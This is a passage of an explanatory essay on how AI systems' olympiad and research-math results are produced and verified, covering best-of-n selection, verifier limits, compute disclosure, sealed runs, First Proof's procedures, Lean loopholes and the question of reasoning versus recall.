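That first try had some human help. Huang and Yang had added a sentence suggesting analytic geometry (working with coordinates) after the statement of problem 2, and had suggested induction after problem 1. They argued that these are standard methods and that a larger system would assign a copy of the model to each standard method anyway, so the hints mostly saved computing power.

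They later tested this by deleting the two sentences without changing the code. Gemini solved both problems again but used more computing power. Hints and computing power can therefore partly replace each other, which matters when judging whether a system had concealed aid. If there are ten plausible methods and a person names the right one, the system may save up to nine-tenths of its work.

The final version also used xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and each model solved problems 1 to 5 without hints.

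| Model | Best of 32 drafts | In Huang and Yang's pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |

Huang and Yang take the first column from MathArena, but their 21.4% for Grok 4 is 9 points, while MathArena's own paper lists 5. They also give the pipeline's accuracy as about 85.7%, which is 36 points, although five complete solutions are worth 35. Both discrepancies are small compared with the gap.

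GPT-5 came out after the exam, so its training data could have included the solutions. In the abstract of the final version of *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang accordingly claim to avoid contamination only for models released before the competition. They published the proofs word for word for anyone to read, but Epoch AI pointed out in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the result.

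A later test is more convincing because outsiders ran it on problems that appeared after the code was public. MathArena ran the published code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 contestants. With the pipeline, it scored 94.5% and would have come third. This improvement is hard to attribute to anything except the pipeline and the extra computing power it used.

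It's less clear how much of the gain comes from computing power alone. For problem 3 of the IMO, Huang and Yang started with 20 drafts. With the self-improvement step, that allows up to 1.3 million tokens of thinking before any checking begins. MathArena's 32 drafts allow about 1.05 million if each uses the same maximum. The limits on drafting were broadly similar, but Huang and Yang's pipeline then used more computing power on reports and corrections. Since MathArena's tournament also used computing power on judging, how each method used its computing power probably mattered at least as much as the amount.

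### Why five checks are weaker than they look

At the invented rates used above, five independent checks would leave fewer than one wrong proof among 10,000 accepted. Huang and Yang had no statistics on their checker, but from long use they believed it seldom missed a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss.

Rerunning the checker helps catch errors it missed by chance. But shared blind spots are a bigger problem here than in a jury of similar AI models, because the same model writes the proof, checks it and reviews the check. Huang and Yang also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to a low 0.1 to avoid random errors. A low temperature tends to make repeated answers more alike, so the five checks probably resembled one another more than five human readings would.

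If half of the wrong proofs that get past the checker contained a mistake it could never detect, 40 wrong proofs in the batch of 1,000 drafts would pass no matter how many times it checked them.

| Checks a proof must pass | Accepted proofs that are right, if checks are independent | Accepted proofs that are right, if half the missed errors are permanently invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
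| 2 | 95% | 79% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 75% |

In the last column, five checks do worse than two because each extra check rejects another tenth of the correct proofs without removing any of the 40 errors that the checks cannot detect.

Problem 6 of 2025 may be an example of a persistent mistake. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column remains uncovered. The pipeline failed with all three models. With Gemini, it produced an easy arrangement of 4,048 tiles and an attempted proof that no smaller number would do. The proof wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans two rows can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in the other.

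A different model might notice what the first one overlooks, and Huang and Yang suggest having Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 criticise each other's work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a system of this kind from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. When its main ChatGPT model gets stuck, it can consult a "council" that includes Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The system had the best score in that test, six or seven out of ten, at significant cost. Models from different companies still learn from much of the same text, so even the members of a mixed council are less independent than the simple arithmetic assumes.

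### What a few lines of code can do

RedNote's dots-note-3.0 could run code, unlike the 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google. According to 机器之心, it used Python to help with its analysis. The rest of its method resembles Huang and Yang's. The system writes several candidate proofs, looks for gaps, revises the proofs, and merges the results of several rounds into one answer. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language and did not use Lean.

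Python can't supply a proof of the kind that IMO markers want, but it can quickly show that a guess is wrong. The easy arrangement for problem 6 uses 2(n − 1) tiles on an n × n grid, which is 4,048 for n = 2025 and 6 for n = 4. A short program that tried every arrangement on a 4 × 4 grid would find one with only five tiles. In this example, each letter is a tile and each dot is an uncovered square:

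```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C is also a counterexample to the assumption in Gemini's attempted proof. It lies to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the uncovered square in the third.

A student could find this arrangement with pencil and paper, but would struggle to search larger grids by hand. A program could find the best values for several small grids, which might reveal the pattern behind the true answer, 2,112. The solver would still have to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles, which is most of the work. In problem 2, the statement to be proved is given but the coordinate calculations are long, so an algebra program would help by doing them without the slips that Gemini made.

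Because dots-note-3.0 could use Python, it earned its 42 points under easier conditions than the 2025 systems that scored 35 or the NVIDIA system that scored 30 in 2026, none of which used tools. How much Python helped depends on the problems, and the only way to find out is to run the same system on the same paper without it. Testers can also limit tool use. On Project Euler, a collection of problems that usually require programming, MathArena lets models run code at most 20 times per problem.

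### Is it fair to submit the best attempt?

Riehl compares best-of-n to students who hand in only their best joint script, which implies that people would also score higher under such a rule. If six students each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, at least one of them will solve it 88% of the time. A country could therefore reach gold level even if none of its students could do so alone.

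Tao thinks it is a mistake to treat an AI system's ability as a single quantity, because what it can do may vary by several orders of magnitude with its resources, the assistance it gets and the way people report the results. On this view, scores of 35 from a student and a machine, or from two machines, measure different things when the formats differ, even if every proof is correct.

Riehl's comparison is imperfect, since six students have different strengths and 32 drafts come from one model. A closer parallel would be one student who takes the exam 32 times and forgets everything in between. Students also discard some attempts when they try an idea on scrap paper and cross it out. But a student has four and a half hours for each paper, while 32 copies of a model working that long have 144 hours in total, and a thousand copies have 4,500 hours, or more than six months.

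The usual reply is that automatic selection is part of the system, since everyone who uses the program benefits from it. This is right if the developer discloses the selection and credits the score to the whole system. Tao's point still holds, though, because the machine's score isn't comparable with a student's.

The reply also covers only selection before marking. Keeping the attempt with the highest mark, as Cline did in its 2026 tests, uses information that no real user would have. A developer could truthfully claim in a press release that the imaginary model with a 20% chance per attempt has a success rate of 20% for a single attempt, 69% with one independent check, 95% with two, or 99.9% if the choice is made after marking.

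Choosing the right attempt to submit without seeing the marks is itself an achievement. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's and Google's 2025 systems had one submission per problem and each produced five proofs without a logical gap. If each submitted proof had a 69% chance of being right, all five would be right 16% of the time. With a 95% chance for each proof, that would rise to about 77%. Each company probably had either a model that rarely made mistakes or a very good way of filtering them out.

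### What companies would need to disclose

Keeping IMO problems secret makes it harder to prepare for them, but it doesn't limit how many attempts a system can make once they are released. *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, overlooks this use of computing power when it argues that full marks must reflect real strength because the problems are secret and nobody can train for them specifically.

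The article also emphasizes how light RedNote's released model is, with only 16 billion parameters active at a time. The computing power needed for each token depends roughly on the number of active parameters. Thirty-two drafts from this model would therefore take about as much computing power as one draft of the same length from a model with 512 billion active parameters.

Developers and testers would settle most disputes of this kind by disclosing the number of attempts per problem, the number of tokens used, the total cost, and who or what chose the submission. They have disclosed this information very unevenly.

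| Run | Attempts per problem | Tokens or cost | What chose the submission | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 32 for each of four submissions | $108 for six submissions | The model, in a knockout | No |
| Huang and Yang, 2025 | 20 first drafts on problem 3 | Up to 32,768 tokens of thinking per step | The model, after five passes | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Several in parallel, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | No |
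| Google, 2025 | Several in parallel, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | The system combined them | No |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | Hundreds of candidates | Published | Its own checking models | No |
| dots-note-3.0, 2026 | Several candidates, number unclear | Unclear | The system revised and merged them | Python |

If we knew how many attempts and tokens a private model used, we could tell whether it was better than the public ones or just had more computing power. If OpenAI's model wrote one draft per problem in 2025, it was far stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 13 points with 32 drafts per problem. If it wrote 10,000, the result is closer to what Huang and Yang got from a public model.

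Who or what chooses which attempt to submit matters most to anyone who suspects hidden human help, while cost determines who can repeat the test. In 2025, MathArena spent over $400 on Gemini's four sets of submissions. A year later, outsiders could get a full set of correct proofs for a few dollars.

OpenAI may have good commercial reasons to withhold the details of its parallel technique, but it could say how many drafts there were, and whether a person chose among them, without revealing how it trained the model.

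## Which checks would expose hidden aid?

When a company discloses how many drafts its system wrote, readers still have to take its word for it. A check is more useful if someone else controls the machine, the problems, the timing or the record of the run. Organisers have tried all of these, mostly outside the IMO.

### Sealed runs on Kaggle

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) comes closest to testing AI under exam conditions. The trading firm XTX Markets launched the $10 million fund in November 2023. The fund reserves $5 million for the first model to reach IMO gold standard in an approved competition and pays only entrants who follow its rules on sharing their work publicly. Teams compete for smaller progress prizes on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests.

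Each team uploads a model and the program that runs it. Kaggle runs the program on its own computers, without internet access, on problems the team has never seen. The team gets back only a score. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the team that won the second contest submitted a model every evening and waited five hours for its score on 50 problems. The team had no way to send the model anything during those hours, so it could not have helped.

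The second contest used 100 new problems. The organisers promised that these would be "AI hard", meaning that brute-force calculation and guesswork would not be enough (quoted in Rute's 2024 forum thread, *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*).

A sealed run also enforces a limit on computing power, which a promise can't do. *Project Ramanujan* (2026), an entrant's account of the third contest, gives the limit as five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes each, and describes fitting eight parallel attempts into that time. Teams can still choose among attempts, but they can't secretly rent extra machines during the run. The limit doesn't cover training beforehand, on which teams may spend as much as they like.

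Repeated scoring reveals a little information, though. If a system's score typically varies by three points from run to run, the best of 100 runs will be seven or eight points above its average, and a team that keeps the version from that run may think the system has improved. Kaggle contests therefore normally base the final ranking on a second set of problems, on which nobody has seen a score.

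By December 2025 an entry in the third contest had solved 38 of the 50 problems, according to the forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. A score of 47 would have earned an extra $1,589,248. Wizwand's *AIMO*, a page that collects benchmark scores from other sources, lists the eventual winner's score as 46. If that is right, the winner missed the extra prize by one problem, but a secondhand figure is weak evidence for an exact score.

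These contests check only numerical answers, so a system can score with a flawed argument that happens to end in the right number. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize announced a competition closer to the IMO, in which systems face six olympiad-style problems and experts mark the proofs. It admits only models built on the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish the training data as well as the weights. Outsiders can therefore search the data for problems similar to those in the competition, which they can't do with most open-weights models.

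OpenAI and Google could not put their strongest private models through such a test without handing them to Kaggle. The method has produced a good deal of evidence about open models, but no direct evidence about the runs that started the argument in July 2025.

### Company machines under an organiser's rules

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), where school students build machine-learning programs, designed its 2026 AI Models Track for companies that want to keep their models in-house. Each organisation may enter up to three models, at most one of them private. The first is free, sponsors get a second free, and each further model costs €25,000. Registration opened on 1 June. The closing date is 15 July in the rules but 27 July on the IOAI's *AI Model Track* web page.

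The rules set two sessions, on 4 and 6 August, each with three tasks and six hours. Entrants receive the tasks when the students start their round, rather than afterwards, as at the 2026 IMO, so they have very little chance of finding a solution online.

The AI system runs on the company's hardware and sends its code to Kaggle, which scores every entry in the same environment. The system may submit up to 50 times per task. A person may start it only with a short prompt that the IOAI supplies, and if it stops, the person may enter only a second supplied prompt telling it to continue. Staff may watch the output and restart a failed service, but they may not solve, correct, debug or edit anything.

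This is much more precise than a general ban on human intervention. An operator who restarts a stalled system would break the rules by adding "try induction" to the message, and the organisers know exactly what the message should have been.

The IOAI allows internet access and search tools, but companies must declare them, along with code execution, private tools, multiple agents and any prompts written by people. It also expects companies to report costs and token counts. The AI system itself must write a short report on each task within 30 minutes of the end of the day.

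To have a score verified, a company must hand over a timestamped record of both sessions, including the model's inputs and outputs, every tool call, and the work of any subagents. The jury members who check the record keep it confidential. Since the company makes the record, it could delete a hint before handing it over. But Kaggle has its own copy of up to 300 submissions, with arrival times, so the company would need a doctored record that still showed how the system got from each submission to the next, which is much harder than leaving the hint out of a press release.

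The track also bars anyone from withdrawing after taking part in a session, so companies can't enter quietly and disappear after a bad result. A company that dislikes its score has 48 hours to choose a pseudonym for the leaderboard, but it then loses the right to a medal. Outsiders can still count the failures, even if they can't tell whose they are. Private models get a ranking but no award, because the jury gives awards only for results it can reproduce. Neither the rules nor the web page lists a fine or future ban for cheating, so the main penalty is the loss of recognition.

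The arrangement is awkward in that each entrant may nominate a jury member, subject to approval, and some entrants may be sponsors. The IOAI also publishes percentiles within the AI track instead of raw scores, so a reader could learn that a model beat most of its rivals but not how many tasks it solved. Under the rules, taking part does not amount to certification of a model.

According to the timetable, results were expected in the second half of September 2026, but no ranking appears to be public as of early December. It's therefore too early to say how well the jury's checks worked.

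### Problems that nobody has published

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but whose solutions they haven't shared, so a system can't look them up. The project has also shown that it matters a lot who runs the test.

On 5 February 2026 the organisers of First Proof posted ten lemmas, minor theorems that help prove a larger result, and gave anyone about a week to work on them. *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the rules banned mathematical input or prodding from people. But participants ran their own systems and nobody checked what they did. Several entries seemed to come from week-long conversations with a model.

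OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how the company produced its entry. Its researchers used a model that was still in training, so it changed during the week. They sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising earlier. After feedback from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They passed material between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts themselves. The company at first thought six of the ten proofs were probably correct, but later lost confidence in one of them.

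OpenAI described all this as "limited human supervision". Without the details, a reader might have thought that people only monitored the system. The help was not hidden, but First Proof's rules forbade at least some of it, so the remaining five proofs can't count as an unaided score.

The organisers got two correct proofs when they tried publicly available models themselves. Scientific American reported that the companies' internal efforts had done far better. As in July 2025, outsiders could not tell whether better models or human help explained the gap. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, even the organisers could not tell in some cases how much the AI had done and how much mathematicians had coaxed out of it.

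For the second batch, which they tested between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran everything. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out the procedure:

1. Contributors supplied a problem with a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They agreed not to discuss it with an AI system unless the provider would keep no record of the conversation, since a question typed into a chatbot can end up in training data.
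2. The organisers tried the candidate problems on several public models under the same no-retention terms. They dropped two problems because the answer followed quickly from published work.
3. Entrants submitted a program that called only publicly available models. The organisers started each one on a fresh cloud computer and gave it ten problems and 24 hours, with no further interaction.
4. They replaced the systems' names with those of animals and sent each solution to two or three expert referees, 30 of whom took part altogether.
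5. They published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the code, the logs and the costs.

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil, the system with a "council" of models, came first with six of the ten problems. First Proof's own later comparison implies seven. ProofCouncil's run cost $3,186, about 27 times the $117 total for a single request per problem to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which scored lower.

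The records also include irregularities that a press release would normally leave out. ProofCouncil has no solution to the sixth problem because of a technical fault. ChatGPT's solution to the same problem came from a separate retry, and nobody recorded how long it took. Timeouts corrupted parts of the run by Princeton's system. Readers may disagree about which systems should have had a second chance, but they can see what happened in each case.

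Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", which seems about right. The programs had to send the problems over the internet to the companies' models, so the runs were not strictly sealed. An employee at one of those companies could in theory have intercepted a request, but would then have had to recognise it and solve a research problem in an unfamiliar field within the few hours the model took to answer.

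Unpublished problems offer less protection against borrowed ideas, because even a careful author may not know everything that is online. Three systems solved the second problem by adapting a published proof of a closely related theorem, in places line by line. In February the organisers had found that an almost identical proof of one problem already existed, and that an archived web page contained a sketch of a proof for another.

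A third batch followed in October under similar rules. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, called directly, solved seven. This time wrong answers lost marks, so a system scored better by returning nothing than by returning a wrong answer. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each entry and links to the logs. Strong results on research problems under these conditions make it hard to argue that AI systems need hidden help from a mathematician to write a good proof.

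### Repeating a run with open weights

Anyone testing an open-weights model can control which tools the model uses and how many attempts it gets, and can publish everything it writes. Testers can run this check on DeepSeekMath-V2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, whose developers reported gold-level scores on the 2025 IMO problems.

Both models came out after the 2025 solutions, so testing them on the 2026 exam would be much more informative. DeepSeek released its model in November 2025, so the copies people downloaded that autumn cannot contain the July 2026 problems. Nemotron-Cascade 2 dates from March 2026, before the 17 April deadline for countries to submit their proposals, so a leak from the IMO's selection committee could hardly have reached its training data.

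An outsider who repeats a company's test has to reproduce its setup faithfully. In July 2025, Rute (2025) noted that anyone could try the open theorem-proving models on the new IMO problems, but expected few people to do so because it was expensive and easy to get wrong. A tester needs the right instructions, version of Lean, and program for feeding failed attempts back to the model. If an outsider gets 20 points where a company got 35, the company may have cheated, or the outsider may have set a limit too low. A failure to reproduce the score is much stronger evidence of hidden aid when the developer has also published the scaffold, as NVIDIA did in 2026.

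Open weights are less help in checking private systems' results on research problems, because no open model is yet known to do as well. In First Proof's October test, the only entry built on an open-weights model, Kimi K3, solved none of the ten problems.

### What Lean certifies

A formal proof settles the question of marking better than any jury. Here is a complete one in Lean, showing that two even numbers add up to an even number:

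```lean
theorem even_sum (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines state the theorem that, for natural numbers a, b, k and m, if a = 2k and b = 2m, then a + b = 2(k + m). The last line is the proof. It tells Lean to replace a and b with 2k and 2m and then multiply out the bracket, which makes the two sides identical. If somebody changed the bracket to (k + m + 1), the two sides would no longer match and Lean would reject the file, regardless of how confident or famous the author was.

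Lean checks only the statement it receives, however, and that may differ from the problem on the exam paper. This line also passes:

```lean
example : (2 : Nat) - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. A translator who forgot this could mistranslate the third problem of 2025, in which f(a) must divide bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Whenever the second term is larger than the first, the difference would become 0, which every number divides. Some students lost marks for using f(2) = 8, which breaks the real condition but would satisfy the mistranslated one. So would every function with f(n) ≥ n, and the constant the problem asks for would not exist.

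Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof have another loophole. The second problem of 2022 asks for all functions f from the positive real numbers to the positive real numbers such that, for each x, exactly one y satisfies x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2. The answer is f(x) = 1/x. With this function, the left side becomes x/y + y/x, which is never below 2 and equals 2 only when y = x. An entrant could instead define the answer as "the set of all functions with the required property", and Lean would accept the resulting trivial proof.

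The checking program for *Compfiles*, a collection of competition problems in Lean, verifies a proof and then prints the answer the entrant supplied, such as the function that sends x to 1/x. A person must then judge whether it really is an answer, which takes seconds.

*Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025) argued that all entrants in a given year should use the same version of Lean. Lean's library of proved results keeps growing, and a newer version might contain the lemma that a problem needs. Reservoir adds that letting entrants write their own Lean statements could introduce bias, and that students normally get one version of the problem in each language. The official Lean translation that Buzzard suggested in 2025, written for a single version of Lean, would fix both issues.

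Checking that formal statements match the original problems becomes harder as the number of proofs grows. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, about 156 of which (42%) had a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Only ten of the results came with the prompts used to produce them.

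The missing prompts matter because a Lean file doesn't show who wrote it. Anyone could have written the three lines about even numbers, or copied them from a forum. A perfect set of Lean proofs rules out lenient marking but not the other four kinds of aid.

### Promises made before the exam

Tao said in July 2025 that he would not comment on self-reported competition results unless the developers had disclosed their methods in advance. Advance disclosure matters because a company that describes its method afterwards may have tried ten and described only the one that worked. It can also decide afterwards which tools were part of the system and which runs counted as attempts, so a run that crashed can be relabelled as a rehearsal.

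The *IMO Grand Challenge*, an earlier proposal for a contest between AI systems, would have settled most of these decisions in advance. Entrants would have had to release an open-source, easily reproducible system before the first day of the IMO. The system would have had four and a half hours for each paper, the same as the students, and no internet access. It would have had to produce Lean proofs that the checker could verify within ten minutes each, with no partial credit. The proposal sets no limit on computing power, so a rich entrant could still have run thousands of copies, but outsiders could have found that out by repeating the run.

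A company that won't publish its system before the exam can instead publish its hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, but the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a company posts the hash of its instructions and scaffold the day before the exam and publishes the files a month later, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether the company altered them.

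A company could post hashes of ten different setups and later reveal only the one that did well, so it should register a single hash with the organisers or promise to reveal every setup it hashed. It should also add random text to short messages before hashing them. Otherwise a reader could hash every plausible answer to a problem and see which one matches. A hash of private weights is useful only if an auditor can eventually examine the weights. Even then, a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was made. It doesn't show whether the company ran that file or whether an engineer typed something extra during the run.

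Anthropic used a simpler commitment in its test of Claude Opus 5 on the 2026 problems. Its human experts marked only the first of the packet's four solutions to each problem. Suppose each solution had only an 80% chance of being correct. Six solutions chosen in advance would all be correct about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If Anthropic had instead marked all 24 and kept the best one for each problem, it would have reported full marks about 99% of the time. Full marks are therefore much stronger evidence of a reliable model when the solutions are chosen in advance than when the best are picked after marking.

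A solution counted as correct only if all three AI judges agreed that it was, a stricter test than a majority vote. The rule for repeating attempts that ran out of space also looks harmless, although difficult problems probably cause both long attempts and wrong answers. It is unclear whether Anthropic chose that rule before the test. Readers also have only the company's word that it specified the order in advance. Posting a hash of the 24 solutions before the experts began would have removed that doubt with almost no effort.

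Advance commitment matters even more when a company chooses its own problems. In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Without the number of problems tried, readers can't work out a success rate. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and gave five systems a budget of $300 per problem to settle them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra settled two (3%), and the others settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that a fixed list does not prevent contamination, since part of a solution may already be in the literature.

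OpenAI did disclose how many problems it tried for its October release. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to roughly 9%. That figure makes the achievement easier to judge without diminishing it.

### What each check covers, and what it costs

The table sets these checks against the five kinds of aid. "First Proof" means the second and third batches, which the organisers ran themselves.

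| Check | Human help | Early sight of problems | Internet and tools | Computing power and selection | Lenient marking | Main cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed run on Kaggle | Rules it out | New problems, but a leak is possible | No internet; the model can run code | Fixed hardware and time | Computer compares answers | Handing over the model |
| IOAI track | Forbidden; jury examines records of verified entries | Tasks arrive as the students start | Allowed if declared | 50 submissions per task; no cap on computing power | Computer scores the code | Confidential records; no withdrawal |
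| First Proof | Almost rules it out | Unpublished problems | Allowed and logged | One submission per problem; costs published | Expert referees who don't know the system | Public models only; code and logs published |
| Repetition with open weights | Rules it out in the repeat | Only if the problems are newer than the model | Tester decides | Tester decides and can report it | Needs a separate check | Giving the model away |
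| Lean proof | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | Rules it out if the statement is right | Work on formal statements |
| Advance commitment | Little protection | Can show that files predate the problems | Fixes what the company says it will use | Fixes the method of selection | Can fix the marking rules | Less freedom to change plans |

A sealed run with Lean proofs, on new problems with official formal statements, would guard against nearly every form of hidden aid. The people who set the problems could still leak them, and solutions could still borrow from the literature. The obstacle is that a developer would have to put its best model on someone else's computers, where a thief could copy the weights, and competitors would learn how good the model was months before its release.

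First Proof avoids this by testing only public models, but it therefore covers fewer systems. Castelvecchi notes that the June rules excluded Google's specialised system Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to enter that month, and Anthropic joined in October. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal tests of AI, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked the laboratories' internal models to be included, to find out how capable the most advanced models were.

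First Proof also takes unrestricted donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It spends the money on creating problems and assessing solutions, and pays none of it to its editors or directors. Referees who don't know which system wrote a proof would find it hard to favour a donor anyway.

For a private model, the IOAI's arrangement looks more realistic than a sealed run. The company keeps the weights on its own machines and shows the record to a few people who promise to keep it secret. The IMO could ask for the same and add an observer in the room, since it already appoints invigilators for more than 600 students. The company would also have to host the observer for two days and risk a bad score that it could not withdraw.

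## Do correct proofs show reasoning or recall?

Even a system on a sealed machine, with new problems and no human contact, may rely heavily on memory. It could recognise each problem as a variant of one in its training data and adapt the old solution.

Recall is quite plausible in olympiad mathematics. Contest problems draw on a limited stock of techniques, such as trying small cases, substituting prime numbers, or looking for a quantity that never changes. Decades of past papers are online with solutions, and models are trained on far more of them than any student has read, as well as on research papers. Epoch AI warned before the 2025 IMO that a model could solve a problem using a trick from an obscure journal article, because organisers may assume that no contestant has seen the article. The third problem of the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs. Models identified the connection,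 but it did not help them enough to solve the problem.

Using a familiar method on an unfamiliar problem still counts as reasoning. The distinction between reasoning and recall depends on whether a system has stored whole solutions or only methods, and on how well it can apply a method to problems unlike those it learned from.

### How hard were the 2025 problems?

Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on a scale called MOHS, where he describes a 50 as "brutal". In August 2025, Epoch AI used his ratings to argue that the gold-level scores revealed little about new abilities.

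| Problem | Rating | Subject | Epoch AI's view of the problem | What the AI systems did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight solves it | Got there with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | The obvious approach works | Took the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Straightforward, with many cases | Took the usual human route |
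| 5 | 15 | Algebra | The obvious approach works | Took the usual human route |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Needs creativity and abstraction | Did not find the answer |

In Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other paper had five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems had already solved harder problems than these, including a USAMO problem rated 30 that Deep Think solved in May 2025 and a problem rated 40 that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 IMO. No problem on the 2025 paper was rated between 25 and 50, so a system that could only just solve a problem rated 25 would have scored the same as one that could solve a 45.

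Before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Two language models then solved problem 3. The problem's low rating came from Chen, and routine methods do solve it, so the rating wasn't just an excuse for a bad forecast.

In Problem 3, f(a) must divide bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. Setting both a and b equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Trying primes next shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Since f(r) = 1, setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r also divides rⁿ. So f(n) must be a power of 2. OpenAI's model made this argument in nearly the same steps. A well-trained student would try these substitutions first, and so would a model trained on thousands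 of similar solutions.

Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's proof of the sixth problem in 2024, the hardest it solved that year, as a long, tedious analysis of cases, made by applying the given property over and over. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for markers resembled it. The proof shows little of what people call insight, but it is good evidence against recall, since nobody would have written such a proof for AlphaProof to reproduce.

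### Two routes through the sunny lines

Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of points with n lines, where a line is called sunny if it is parallel to none of the triangle's sides. It was the easiest problem for people, but no public model solved it in MathArena's July tests.

The human solution starts with the edge of the triangle, which contains 3n − 3 points. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. That is fewer than 3n − 3 when n is at least 4, so one of the lines must run along a whole side. That line isn't sunny, so removing it leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where a quick check shows that there can be 0, 1 or 3 sunny lines, but not 2.

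Chen covers the step from the larger triangle to the smaller one in one sentence, and a person looking at a drawing sees it at once. Epoch AI found that Google's and OpenAI's systems both wrote paragraphs of algebra for it. In coordinates, the points are the pairs of positive integers (x, y) with x + y ≤ n + 1. If the line x = 1 is removed, a solver can set x′ = x − 1, rewrite the remaining points as pairs with x′ + y ≤ n, and check that no line has changed direction. The other two sides need similar checks.

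Epoch AI thinks that language models lack spatial intuition and needed more thinking time to work around this. That seems right, and it makes simple recall less likely, because a system that had stored a neat solution would not have needed the longer route. But this evidence comes from only one step in one easy problem, and reducing a problem to a smaller copy of itself is among the most common ideas in the archive.

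### Why problem 6 was different

Problem 6 is to tile a 2025 × 2025 grid, leaving one uncovered square in each row and column. The fewest tiles possible is 2,112, not the obvious 4,048.

One way to prove this is to read the columns from left to right and write down the row number of each uncovered square, which gives a list of 2,025 different numbers. Let a be the length of the longest rising sequence that can be picked out of the list in order, and b the length of the longest falling one. The covering needs at least 2025 + a + b − 3 tiles. By a theorem that Paul Erdős and George Szekeres published in 1935, a × b is at least 2,025, so a + b is at least 90 and the covering needs at least 2,112 tiles. If the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal, as in the obvious arrangement, a is 2,025 and b is 1, so the lower bound is 4,048.

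The Erdős–Szekeres theorem is standard olympiad material, so the models had surely met it. But nothing in a question about tiles suggests rising and falling sequences, and a solver must also work out how those sequences force extra tiles. Epoch AI says the problem demands abstraction, creativity and a long chain of steps all at once. The models' failure is what we would expect if they do well only on problems that resemble familiar ones, but a competent student would probably have failed too, since only five contestants had full marks that year.

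### What full marks in 2026 add

The perfect scores of 2026 are harder to explain by familiarity, because they cover two problems on which at least half the students scored zero. The gold cut-off was also six points lower than in 2025. Student scores suggest that the 2026 paper tested the range of difficulty that the 2025 paper missed, though they can't place these two problems on Chen's scale.

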